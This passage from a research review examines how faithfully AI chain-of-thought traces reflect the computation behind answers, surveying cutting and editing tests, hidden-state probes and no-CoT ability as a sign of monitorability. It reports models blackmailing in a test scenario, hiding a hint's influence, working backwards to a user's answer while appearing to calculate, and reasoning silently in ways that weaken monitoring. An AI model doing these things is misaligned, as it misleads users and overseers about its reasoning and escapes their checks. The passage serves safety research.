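The experiments tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 traces per question. In one question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. In the original trace, the assistant multiplied these and reached the right answer, 7.2%. When another model changed the 24% to 20% in the trace, the assistant continued from there and calculated 6%. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

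The table gives results for five of the eight sets. Each of the two dependence scores is roughly the share of altered traces that led to a different answer, averaged over positions in the trace.

| Question set | Trace cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
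| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

How much the answer depended on the written steps varied greatly between tasks, and it did not correspond to how much the steps improved accuracy. On LogiQA, the steps often changed the answer but barely raised accuracy, so they must have made almost as many right answers wrong as they corrected.

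Dots in place of the trace did not improve accuracy, and reworded traces did about as well as the originals. Both results suggest that these models benefited from the content of the text. A model that can already answer a question has less use for a trace, which would explain why, on seven of the eight sets, writing one changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model.

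These traces averaged only four sentences, and later models write far longer ones. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) compared four newer models' answers to 100 school-level word problems with and without reasoning. The answers differed in 26% of cases for Gemini-3-flash, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2 and 54% for GPT-5.2. But when Mehta sampled five traces per problem instead of one, Claude's figure rose to 89%. Sampling more traces cannot make the answer depend more on each one, so the jump probably comes from how the study collected or compared the answers.

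### Scoring a whole trace

Yu and colleagues turned the cutting test into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They cut the trace after each of its $T$ tokens and record $p_k$, the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after reading only the first $k$. They then compare each $p_k$ with $p_T$, the probability after the full trace:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

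JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a yes-or-no outcome it is

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = h\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}h(p) - \tfrac{1}{2}h(q)$$

where $h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of an event with probability $p$. With logarithms to base 2, JS runs from 0 to 1.

Here are two invented traces of four steps each, cut after every step instead of every token:

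| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled at once: probability | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | |
| Settled at once: JS | 0.007 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Builds up: probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | |
| Builds up: JS | 0.620 | 0.371 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.283 |

CIR separates these traces well, but it also depends on where in the trace the model settles on its answer. If the model adds twelve redundant checks to the second trace, CIR falls from 0.283 to 0.071, even though the first four steps matter as much as before. If the probability instead stays at 0.10 for three steps and jumps to 0.95 at the fourth, CIR rises to 0.465, even though three of the four steps had no measurable effect. A change in CIR after training may therefore partly reflect a change in how much the model checks its work.

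Yu and colleagues' other score is Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). They delete every exact copy of the answer from the trace and give the rest to a verifier, GPT-4o mini, which answers once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they differ. If the question asks for the area of a triangle with base 8 and height 6, the trace "multiply the base by the height and halve it" would score 0, because the numbers appear only in the question. The trace "8 × 6 = 48, and half of that is the area" would score 1.

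Yu and colleagues call SR permissive because a trace can score 1 with steps missing. A trace that only copied the question could also score 1, so they use a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question too. Both versions require the verifier's two answers to match but not to be correct, so a trace with a serious mistake can be fully "sufficient".

### Measures that disagree

Jia and colleagues measure dependence inside the model instead of cutting the text. They block the answer tokens from using the hidden states of the trace, or those of the prompt, and calculate how far the answer's probabilities move:

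$$\text{necessity} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\big)$$

$$\text{direct effect of the prompt} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\big)$$

$P$ is the prompt, $C$ the trace and $A$ the answer. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If a trace is faithful, its necessity score should be high and the prompt should have little direct effect on the answer. Jia and colleagues also calculate how strongly the answer responds to tiny changes in each token's representation, and how much of this sensitivity comes from the trace and how much from the prompt. They assess sufficiency by measuring how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading the trace.

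To validate these measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B credited the hint in 89.4% of its traces and the DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the sensitivity and uncertainty measures, but it scored lower on the blocking measure of necessity. They conclude that blocking is unreliable on its own.

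One comparison of two models is weak support for that conclusion, because a useless measure would rank them correctly half the time. Crediting a hint is also a form of disclosure, and a model could disclose more while depending less on its trace. They report a second, more convincing problem. In a model trained to repair code, the blocking measure of the prompt's direct effect rose and fell with the model's certainty about its answer, so it did not measure only shortcuts.

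In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether measures of faithfulness agree. They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to do better on one measure, then checked whether the others improved. Four of the measures, which they call contextual, were the text edits of Lanham and colleagues. For a parametric measure, they instead altered the model's weights by training it to forget the information in one step, then checked whether its answer changed.

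Training on the parametric measure improved the contextual ones in 47 of 55 comparisons, and training on a contextual measure improved the parametric one in 40 of 48. Results were less consistent among the four text edits, where training on one improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons. Training models to react to inserted mistakes made them worse on the rewording test in 8 of 12 cases. This conflict makes sense because a model passes the rewording test by keeping its answer and the other three by changing it.

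The average improvements were only 0.01 to 0.02 on scores from −1 to 1, so the counts show the direction of small changes. They still suggest that a result from one test should not be treated as a measure of faithfulness in general.

### Finding the steps that matter

A score for the whole trace does not show which step mattered. Du and colleagues, whose restart experiments came up earlier, define the importance of a step as its advantage:

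$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the probability that the model reaches its original answer from the text $s$ just before the step, and $Q(s,a)$ is the same probability after adding step $a$. This advantage belongs to a single step, unlike the GRPO advantage, which every token in a rollout shares. The probabilities are estimated from 50 continuations at each position. A step is "consequential" if it very probably changes the probability of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, on Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps were consequential.

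Other models have trouble picking out these steps by reading. The table gives the average precision of the fine-tuned models; random choice would score about 0.02. Because the importance estimates are noisy, even a perfect reader would score only about 0.5 to 0.6.

| Reader, on familiar types of problem | Responses with wrong answers | Responses with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
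| Approximate ceiling | 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best model without fine-tuning scored about one-ninth of the ceiling. On wrong answers, the fine-tuned models matched the ceiling's precision for the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, but not for lower-ranked steps. Even this result may overstate their ability, because statements of the final answer were consequential more often than any other type of step in wrong responses, and they are easy to spot and don't explain what went wrong.

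A wrong answer may also have no single decisive step. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B moved gradually towards its wrong answer in 59% of cases. One step accounted for at least half of the movement in only 24%. An analyst who must name one primary error per rollout, as in the field theory study, will often have to choose among several partial causes.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) also restarted models from each sentence, with 100 rollouts per position, and found that sentences organising the solution mattered more than individual calculations. The pattern held in a second model, tested on ten right and ten wrong solutions. However, a calculation can get an importance score near zero even if the answer requires it, because writing it down changes no probabilities if the model would perform the same calculation on every attempt.

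Another method in *Thought Anchors* hides one step from the model and measures how the probabilities of a later step change. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the resulting scores with a map of which earlier steps each step appears to build on. The scores predicted those links barely better than choosing the nearest earlier steps. The models may use steps in ways the text does not suggest, but the method may also detect distant connections poorly.

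### Mistakes that leave the answer right

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) show that reasoning models often detect mistakes inserted into their traces. An answer that survives an inserted mistake is therefore not necessarily evidence that the model ignored its trace. They took correct traces from nine models, changed the text at five positions and sampled eight continuations each time. Their seven changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact and an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph. In most conditions, a majority of continuations still reached the right answer on nearly every problem. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five wrong steps, separated by the models' own reasoning.

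In one example, the inserted text gave a false rule about multiplying by 9. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. A dependence test would score this as no change, although the model clearly used the inserted sentence.

Expressions of doubt became more common after most kinds of change, and von Recum and colleagues consider them central to recovery. But adding the word "Wait" after a wrong step raised the share of logic problems for which most answers were right by less than one percentage point. There was little room for improvement, but the result is still only weak evidence that the word itself helps.

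Rewording instead removed many expressions of doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the field theory study's starting model, also became about 60% shorter. Lanham and colleagues had found that rewording did not reduce accuracy, but their short traces probably expressed little doubt to begin with.

Every model had already solved all of these problems, and another model wrote the mistakes. Models may recover much less often on harder problems, or from mistakes that reflect their own misunderstanding.

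A model can also recover from an error without mentioning it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) sorted recoveries by hand according to whether the model identified the error. If it did, the right answer is consistent with the text; otherwise, some of the computation must have happened outside the text, as in the triangle example from Barez and colleagues. Such cases may be rare in natural traces. Arcuschin and colleagues searched for silently corrected errors and found them only on problems the model had probably seen in training.

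Most mistakes seem to do no harm because the model never builds on them. Lee and colleagues mapped 1,260 traces and followed each mistake forward. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of faulty steps had no link to a final answer, 6.0% led to a right answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one. The traces included many successful attempts, so the share leading to a wrong answer would be higher among failed attempts alone. A language model inferred the links from the text, so an answer may not depend on the steps it appears to use.

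In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from a supplied text, 49.5% of traces with at least one step unfaithful to that text still ended in the right answer. Sometimes this happened because the model corrected itself or used something it remembered in place of the supplied information. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a more extreme case, where a derivation breaks down and then jumps to the right answer. When the researchers asked for answers without any reasoning, the right one was among the model's top candidates for 83% of these problems, compared with 63% of problems where the model had reached the right answer through other kinds of faulty reasoning. This is consistent with the model having remembered many of the answers, though 63% is also high.

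### Edited text and repeated steps

All tests that edit a trace share a weakness, because the model has to continue from text it might never have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in a scenario where models often resort to blackmail. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Some were handwritten or taken from other traces. They got others by resampling the model at the same point until it wrote a sentence with the intended meaning.

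Foreign sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail, while the model's own sentences reduced it by up to 100% in some cases. About a quarter of the foreign sentences also had no visible effect on the next few lines, compared with 11% of the model's own. Researchers who used only handwritten edits would have concluded that the trace hardly mattered. But the larger effect of the model's own sentences may not come only from their intended meaning, since a sentence the model writes to express doubt might also announce a new plan.

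If removing a sentence doesn't change the answer, the model may have written the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore count how many times they must resample before an idea stays out of the trace, then measure its effect. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds and had almost no effect on the decision to blackmail. Statements of a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect. In the ordinary test, which removes a sentence only once, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

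### Testing whether a labelled error caused a wrong answer

These results help to refine the correction test suggested earlier for Woodward and colleagues' error labels. Take again the line where the model writes that $\gamma^5$ squares to $-\mathbb{I}$. The researcher returns to the original trace, not the cleaned one, and samples 100 continuations from each of three versions. The numbers here are invented:

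| Version of the trace | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keep the wrong line and continue after it | 4 |
| Correct the line and continue after it | 61 |
| Delete the line and let the model write its own | 10 |

Correcting the line raises the success rate from 4% to 61%, a gain of 57 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, so the mistake was a major cause of failure. Deleting it raises the rate by only 6 points, to about 10% (0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 61%), because the model makes the same mistake about 90% of the time when it reaches this point. By the definition of Du and colleagues, adapted to right answers, the wrong line therefore has an advantage of only about −6 points. Advantage compares the chance of success after a step with the chance before it, so it understates the harm done by habitual mistakes, which are the most important ones to find when studying training.

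The first row matters as much as the second. If the model reached the right answer in 55 of 100 continuations with the mistake still in place, it would recover from it more often than not, and the original failure would need another explanation.

The corrected line should come from the model where possible. About 10 of the 100 continuations from the third version will contain the right formula, and the researcher can restart from those. If the model never writes it, someone has to correct the line by hand, changing as little as possible. It then helps to run a control in which the same person rewords the line but leaves the mistake in. Any improvement in the control comes from the editing. The researcher should also count how often the mistake returns later, since a correction that the model soon overrides will look ineffective.

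If a trace contains several errors, correcting the marked one may have little effect even though it matters. For example, if two mistakes are each enough to make the answer wrong, correcting either one might leave the success rate near 4%, while correcting both raises it to 60%. When an analyser reports several major errors, the researcher therefore needs to correct them together as well as separately.

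To compare types of error, the researcher can test a random sample of each type and multiply its average effect by how often it occurs. On the ten shared field theory problems, the RL model made 0.28 factual and 0.64 mathematical errors per failure. If correcting a factual error raised success by 40 points on average and correcting a mathematical one raised it by 10, factual errors would reduce success more (0.28 × 40 = 11.2 against 0.64 × 10 = 6.4), even though they are less than half as common. These products are only a rough guide because the effects of several errors in one trace do not simply add up.

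Testing 200 errors, with three versions of each and 50 continuations per version, takes 30,000 partial rollouts. This is manageable, since the RL run used about ten times as many attempts for training.

### Dependence and meaning

Even a large effect on the answer shows only that the text influenced it, not that the model reached it by the stated reasoning. A hint can influence the answer through a trace that never mentions the hint. Macar and colleagues studied this using traces in which DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B had followed a professor's wrong suggestion without mentioning it. They removed the suggestion from the prompt and gave the same model the opening sentences of each trace. Across 40 questions, the model gave the professor's answer more often when they supplied more of the trace. The effect usually built up gradually rather than coming from a single sentence.

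In Levy and colleagues' program for the Catalan numbers, which adds 10 to every value it stores, a step can affect the result without meaning what it appears to mean. The program stores the fourth number, 5, as 15. Changing the 15 to 16 just before the program calculates its last result changes that result from 42 to 44, so the result depends on the stored value. But someone who took the stored numbers at face value would have expected the result to rise by 22.

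Researchers can make the test stricter by predicting the new answer before making the edit. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, their model went on to calculate 6%, as the altered sentence implied. This is much stronger evidence that the model used the number in its calculation than a change to an arbitrary answer would be. Researchers can make such predictions for calculations, formulas and lines of code, but rarely for a change of plan or an expression of doubt, where several continuations would be reasonable.

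## Measuring what a model works out without writing it down

Editing a trace shows how its words affect the answer, but not how the question affects the answer through the hidden states. The online essay *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reviews earlier experiments that rule out the simplest explanation, in which the question affects the answer only through the trace. To study the reasoning a model doesn't write down, researchers either examine its hidden states or stop it from writing a trace and measure what it can still solve.

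### Predicting the answer from hidden states

Bangera and Gupta used probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect errors from hidden states. Probes can also predict a model's answers. Researchers build such a probe by collecting the model's traces on multiple-choice questions, saving the hidden states, and labeling each trace with the option the model chose. They then apply the probe to the beginnings of new traces. If it predicts the final answer from the first few sentences, the hidden states contained information about that answer before the model wrote most of its reasoning.

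The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses the hidden state of a single token. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that linear probes did little better than chance on long traces, probably because only some tokens carry information about the answer. They used an attention probe instead, which in outline takes a weighted average of the hidden states $h_t$ of all the tokens so far:

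$$p(\text{option}) = \text{softmax}\Big(W\sum_t a_t h_t + b\Big)$$

The weights $a_t$ add up to 1, and training adjusts them so that informative tokens count most. $W$ and $b$ convert the average into a score for each option, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

Boppana and colleagues compared this probe with two other ways of predicting the answer from a partial trace. One forced the model to answer early, as in Lanham and colleagues' cutting test. The other used a monitor, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which read only the text and could reply "N/A" if no answer was apparent yet. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA.

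On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, long before the monitor could tell which option the model would choose. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The next table gives the average difference between how steeply the accuracy curves rose, so a score near 0 means that they rose together:

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
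|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These scores depend heavily on where the curves begin. On MMLU, the probe had little room to improve and the monitor started far behind it, so any set of questions that a model can mostly answer immediately will score high. The contrast between easy and hard questions is much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores on the hard questions are more than half its scores on the easy ones.

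Boppana and colleagues call text "performative" if the model keeps reasoning without revealing that it is already confident in its answer. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was given a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although a probe had predicted the model's eventual answer with more than 90% confidence before the trace began.

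The model may use the rest of the trace to check a first guess, so an early prediction that turns out to be right doesn't prove that the rest had no purpose. Another example shows that such checks can matter. On a question about Python, the probe's confidence in one option rose to 90%, but after the model identified a difference between Python 2 and Python 3, both the trace and the probe switched to another option.

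Still, most of the later text made little difference to accuracy. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, and using the probe's prediction as the answer, kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of its accuracy and saved half the tokens.

Smaller models' answers became predictable later in the trace. The study tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, including the 7-billion-parameter model that Woodward and colleagues started from. On MMLU, the probe could predict the full model's answer almost immediately, but its accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version stayed flat until late in the trace. This is mildly reassuring about the field theory study, because its problems were far harder for that model than MMLU questions.

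The probes also give some evidence about whether self-correction in the text reflects real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These traces had 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such remarks usually reflect real uncertainty. Their abstract says the remarks occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in confidence, but a twofold difference is too small to support that claim. The less confident traces probably also came from harder questions, which could separately increase doubt in the text and in the hidden states. The researchers also checked whether individual remarks coincided with shifts in the probe's confidence, and the results varied between models and question sets.

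### Turning hidden states into words

An answer probe shows when an answer becomes predictable, but not what else the model represents along the way. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to describe the hidden states in words throughout a trace. They used a tool called the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a hidden state $h$ in layer $\ell$ makes the model more likely to produce:

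$$\text{lens}_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how a small change in that layer affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, averaged over ordinary text. The model normally uses the matrix $W_U$ to convert its final hidden state into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step.

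Their detector, VERITAS, works in three steps:

1. Take pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, and divide each trace into five parts.
2. In each layer and part, find the words most associated with the faithful traces.
3. Measure how strongly a new trace's hidden states match those words and how the match changes, then use these measurements to classify the trace.

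In one set of traces, the hidden states of faithful traces matched words such as "text", "provided" and "assess" more strongly than those of unfaithful ones. Wang, He and colleagues suggest that faithful reasoning stays closer to the task.

They tested VERITAS on five sets of traces using balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful traces, for which guessing scores 0.5:

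| Method | Qwen3-4B hidden states | Llama-3.1-8B hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| Best other method | 0.655 | 0.644 |
| Language model reading the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |

The last row probably understates what reading can achieve, because the judges were old models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters. VERITAS's accuracy varied from above 0.85 on one set to 0.62–0.64 on biomedical questions.

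A more basic problem is that most of the hidden states did not come from the model that wrote the trace. Wang, He and colleagues fed each finished trace to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and recorded those two models' hidden states, but other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written most of the traces. The results therefore show that a second model's hidden states contain clues about whether a trace is faithful, but not that VERITAS detected the computation that produced the trace, although the paper's title suggests it did.

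The labels also have limits. In the set with the highest scores, a trace counted as "faithful" if it acknowledged a misleading hint, so the label measures disclosure. In the other four sets, experts judged the traces, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to relying on human opinion applies no matter how well the experts agreed.

### Tracing the computation behind one answer

Attribution graphs are meant to show how parts of a model's computation led to a particular output. Researchers first train a second network to imitate parts of the model using "features", internal signals that each respond to something recognisable, such as a number near 36. For a single prompt, they draw the active features as points and connect them with lines that show how much each contributed to the others and to the next token. After removing the weak connections, they can look for a route from the question to the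 answer.

In 2025, Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the source of the addition example near the start. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article about the research, describes three cases in which the model's written reasoning had different relationships to its graph:

| Problem | Written reasoning | What the graph showed |
|---|---|---|
| A simple calculation | Showed the steps of the calculation | The same steps |
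| A harder calculation | Described using a calculator | A guess |
| The harder calculation, with the user's proposed answer | Appeared to confirm the answer | Steps working back from the proposed answer |

A model can work backwards from a user's answer while appearing to calculate it. Suppose the user has proposed 4 and the last step is to multiply by 5. The model can divide 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then write 0.8 as the result of the previous step. The last step will then be correct and give the user's answer.

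A guessed calculation can mislead error analysis. If the model guesses a number, presents it as calculated, and uses it in the next line, the answer depends on the written number, and correcting that number could correct the answer. The trace would then pass a test of whether the answer depends on it, even though it misstates where the number came from. If the guess is wrong, an annotator would probably record a mathematical error, although the model did no calculation.

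These graphs provide much more detail than a probe, but each covers a single prompt and explains one output token, so a trace of 10,000 tokens would need thousands of graphs. The imitation network also reproduces only part of the model's computation, and the missing part might include the steps that led to the output. Three cases can show that each kind of reasoning occurs in this model, but not how often.

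### Changing the hidden states

A probe can find information that the model never uses. For example, hidden states may reveal that an arithmetic prompt is in French, although the language has no bearing on the sum. An answer probe might rely on features of the question that happen to predict the model's choice. To establish that a hidden state contributed to an answer, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answer changes.

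Activation patching does this by copying hidden states from one run of a model into another. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), the earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues, recommends such tests before anyone treats a trace as an explanation. Chen, Plaat and van Stein applied patching to two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B, working on school-level word problems. They ran each model with and without a prompt for step-by-step reasoning, then copied a small set of features from the run with the prompt into the run without it. This made the answer significantly more probable in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one.

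The result shows that some internal features associated with written reasoning can affect the answer even when the reasoning is missing, but not that the written steps describe those features accurately. Both models are also very small by current standards.

The same idea could test the early predictions in *Reasoning Theater*. Suppose a probe predicts option B at the start of a trace. A researcher could shift the hidden states towards option C, let the model write its trace, and compare the outcomes:

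| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The model argues for C and answers C | The early state influenced both the trace and the answer |
| The model argues for B but answers C | The early state influenced the answer without passing through the argument |
| The model argues for B and answers B | The model did not use that information, or it recovered from the change |

A shift of the same size in a random direction would serve as a control, since any large disturbance may change an answer. In the first case, the researcher could also put the new trace into an unaltered run. If the model still answers C, the text is enough to produce that answer without the shift.

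A model might never produce an artificial hidden state on its own, just as it might never write a sentence that researchers insert into its trace. Making only small changes, or copying states from the model's other attempts at the same question, reduces this risk. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers have only for open models.

### What a model can solve without a trace

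Researchers can also measure unwritten reasoning without access to hidden states, by telling the model to answer immediately and seeing which problems it can still solve. The model's score, called its no-CoT ability, indicates how much reasoning a trace could leave out.

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, shows how such a test works for mathematics. The prompt contains ten solved examples and tells the model to give only a number, with no words or reasoning. In a follow-up, Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, expressed the results as a time horizon, which is the time people need for problems that the model solves half the time. A typical curve for estimating it is

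$$P(\text{solve}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $H$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as problems get longer. When $t = H$, the probability is one half. Greenblatt estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months.

If a model never solves a type of problem without a trace but often solves it with one, the trace must be contributing to the solution. METR relied on this inference when it sorted its clues. The inference no longer holds when a model has high no-CoT ability, but Dhoot and colleagues' results showed that such a model will not necessarily leave its work out of the trace.

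One weakness of no-CoT ability as an upper limit on unwritten work is that it applies separately to each stretch between written results, and a trace can have many such stretches. A model that can do three minutes' worth of work silently might solve a half-hour problem by writing only ten or so intermediate results. Like the stored values in Levy and colleagues' Catalan program, these results would leave out the operations between them.

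The other weakness is that extra text can help even if it contains no reasoning. Greenblatt found that recent models did better when the prompt repeated the problem or included filler tokens, whereas dots had not helped the model that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023. Each extra token gives the model more hidden states in which to work in parallel. A long trace has thousands of tokens, so a model may do more silent work while writing it than it can in a short no-CoT test. But filler does not allow a longer chain of dependent steps, which still has to pass through the text. A stricter test would replace the trace with filler of the same length.

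### Pretraining, architecture and the trend

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied what makes no-CoT ability rise, along with how well models can control what appears in their traces. One factor was better pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. The usual measure of its quality is perplexity:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

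Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity before later training reasoned better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also improved this reasoning.

A plausible reason is that human writing often skips steps. A textbook may state the result of an integral without working it out, and a model that can do the integral internally will predict the next token better. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks developers to publish both measures for their models. But models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and trained on more data, so a correlation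 across models cannot show which of these differences matters.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives cleaner evidence about the effect of architecture. Its "looped" models pass each token through their middle layers several times, so they can perform more sequential steps before writing anything. In a research version with an adjustable number of loops, the no-CoT time horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. The weights stayed the same, so neither extra facts nor extra training explains the gain. More passes did not improve scores on tests of factual knowledge.

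The model's traces also remained legible but became shorter as the number of loops increased, so a reader could follow every sentence and still see less of the computation.

The strongest current models have moved in the same direction. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), many of the properties that make models easier to monitor were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested earlier.

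Extrapolating Greenblatt's trend gives a horizon of about 7 minutes by September 2026, nine months after the 3.5-minute estimate. At that rate, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take about two years. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have used different problems and ways of estimating human time, but the jump is too large to dismiss for those reasons alone.

Astra had already caused a dispute in September, when safety researchers argued that it did less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Much of the alarm followed a press report about a new architecture. Greenblatt said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). A no-CoT test is useful in such a dispute because outsiders can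 run it without knowing how a model is built, though they have to trust that a closed service is not generating hidden reasoning tokens before it replies.

The dispute also offers a small check on no-CoT ability as a proxy for monitorability. In its documentation for Astra, quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI reported that the model's traces contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The two measures therefore agreed here, but one model is not enough to establish how closely they correspond in general, and OpenAI calls no-CoT ability an imperfect proxy.

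Greater no-CoT ability also makes errors harder to classify. If a model goes straight from $(2x-1)^2$ to a wrong expansion, a reader cannot tell which term caused the problem. The model may also appear to make fewer errors simply because it writes fewer steps. Researchers who compare models before and after training can check for this by asking both versions for the same intermediate results without a chain of thought. If the trained model is much better at producing them immediately, its written errors may have fallen partly because it no longer writes down some of the steps.

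## How RL and SFT change faithfulness

Error counts from before and after training are comparable only if the model's traces are about equally faithful both times. Several groups have measured faithfulness at different points in training. Ordinary RL raised it in some experiments, lowered it in others and barely changed it in a few. None of these experiments rewarded faithfulness, so any change was a side effect.

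### RL on tasks that need no trace

Yu and colleagues tracked their two scores, causal importance (CIR) and sufficiency (SR), during RL. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 40 types of puzzle and exercise, with 20,000 examples of each. The model's developers had trained it to follow instructions, but not to write a trace before answering.

CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the trace short hardly changed the answer. To test whether the traces were useful, Yu and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on each task to answer without writing a trace. On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the copy that wrote traces was on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than the copy that didn't. On the other tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

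Some traces contained no reasoning. By the end of its training on Futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters wrote only "reasoning process here" as its trace, copying the phrase from the instructions in its prompt. Such a trace has a CIR near zero, but it would not mislead anyone about why an answer was wrong, as a fluent derivation with the same score could. Interpreting a fall in CIR therefore requires reading the traces.

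GRPO does little to prevent this decline on tasks a model can learn to solve without writing out its steps. Suppose 20% of attempts contain worked steps and succeed 55% of the time, while the rest contain only vague remarks and succeed 50% of the time. By Wen and colleagues' formula, the attempts with worked steps get an average advantage of +0.08, compared with +1.46 in the earlier example, so training hardly reinforces them.

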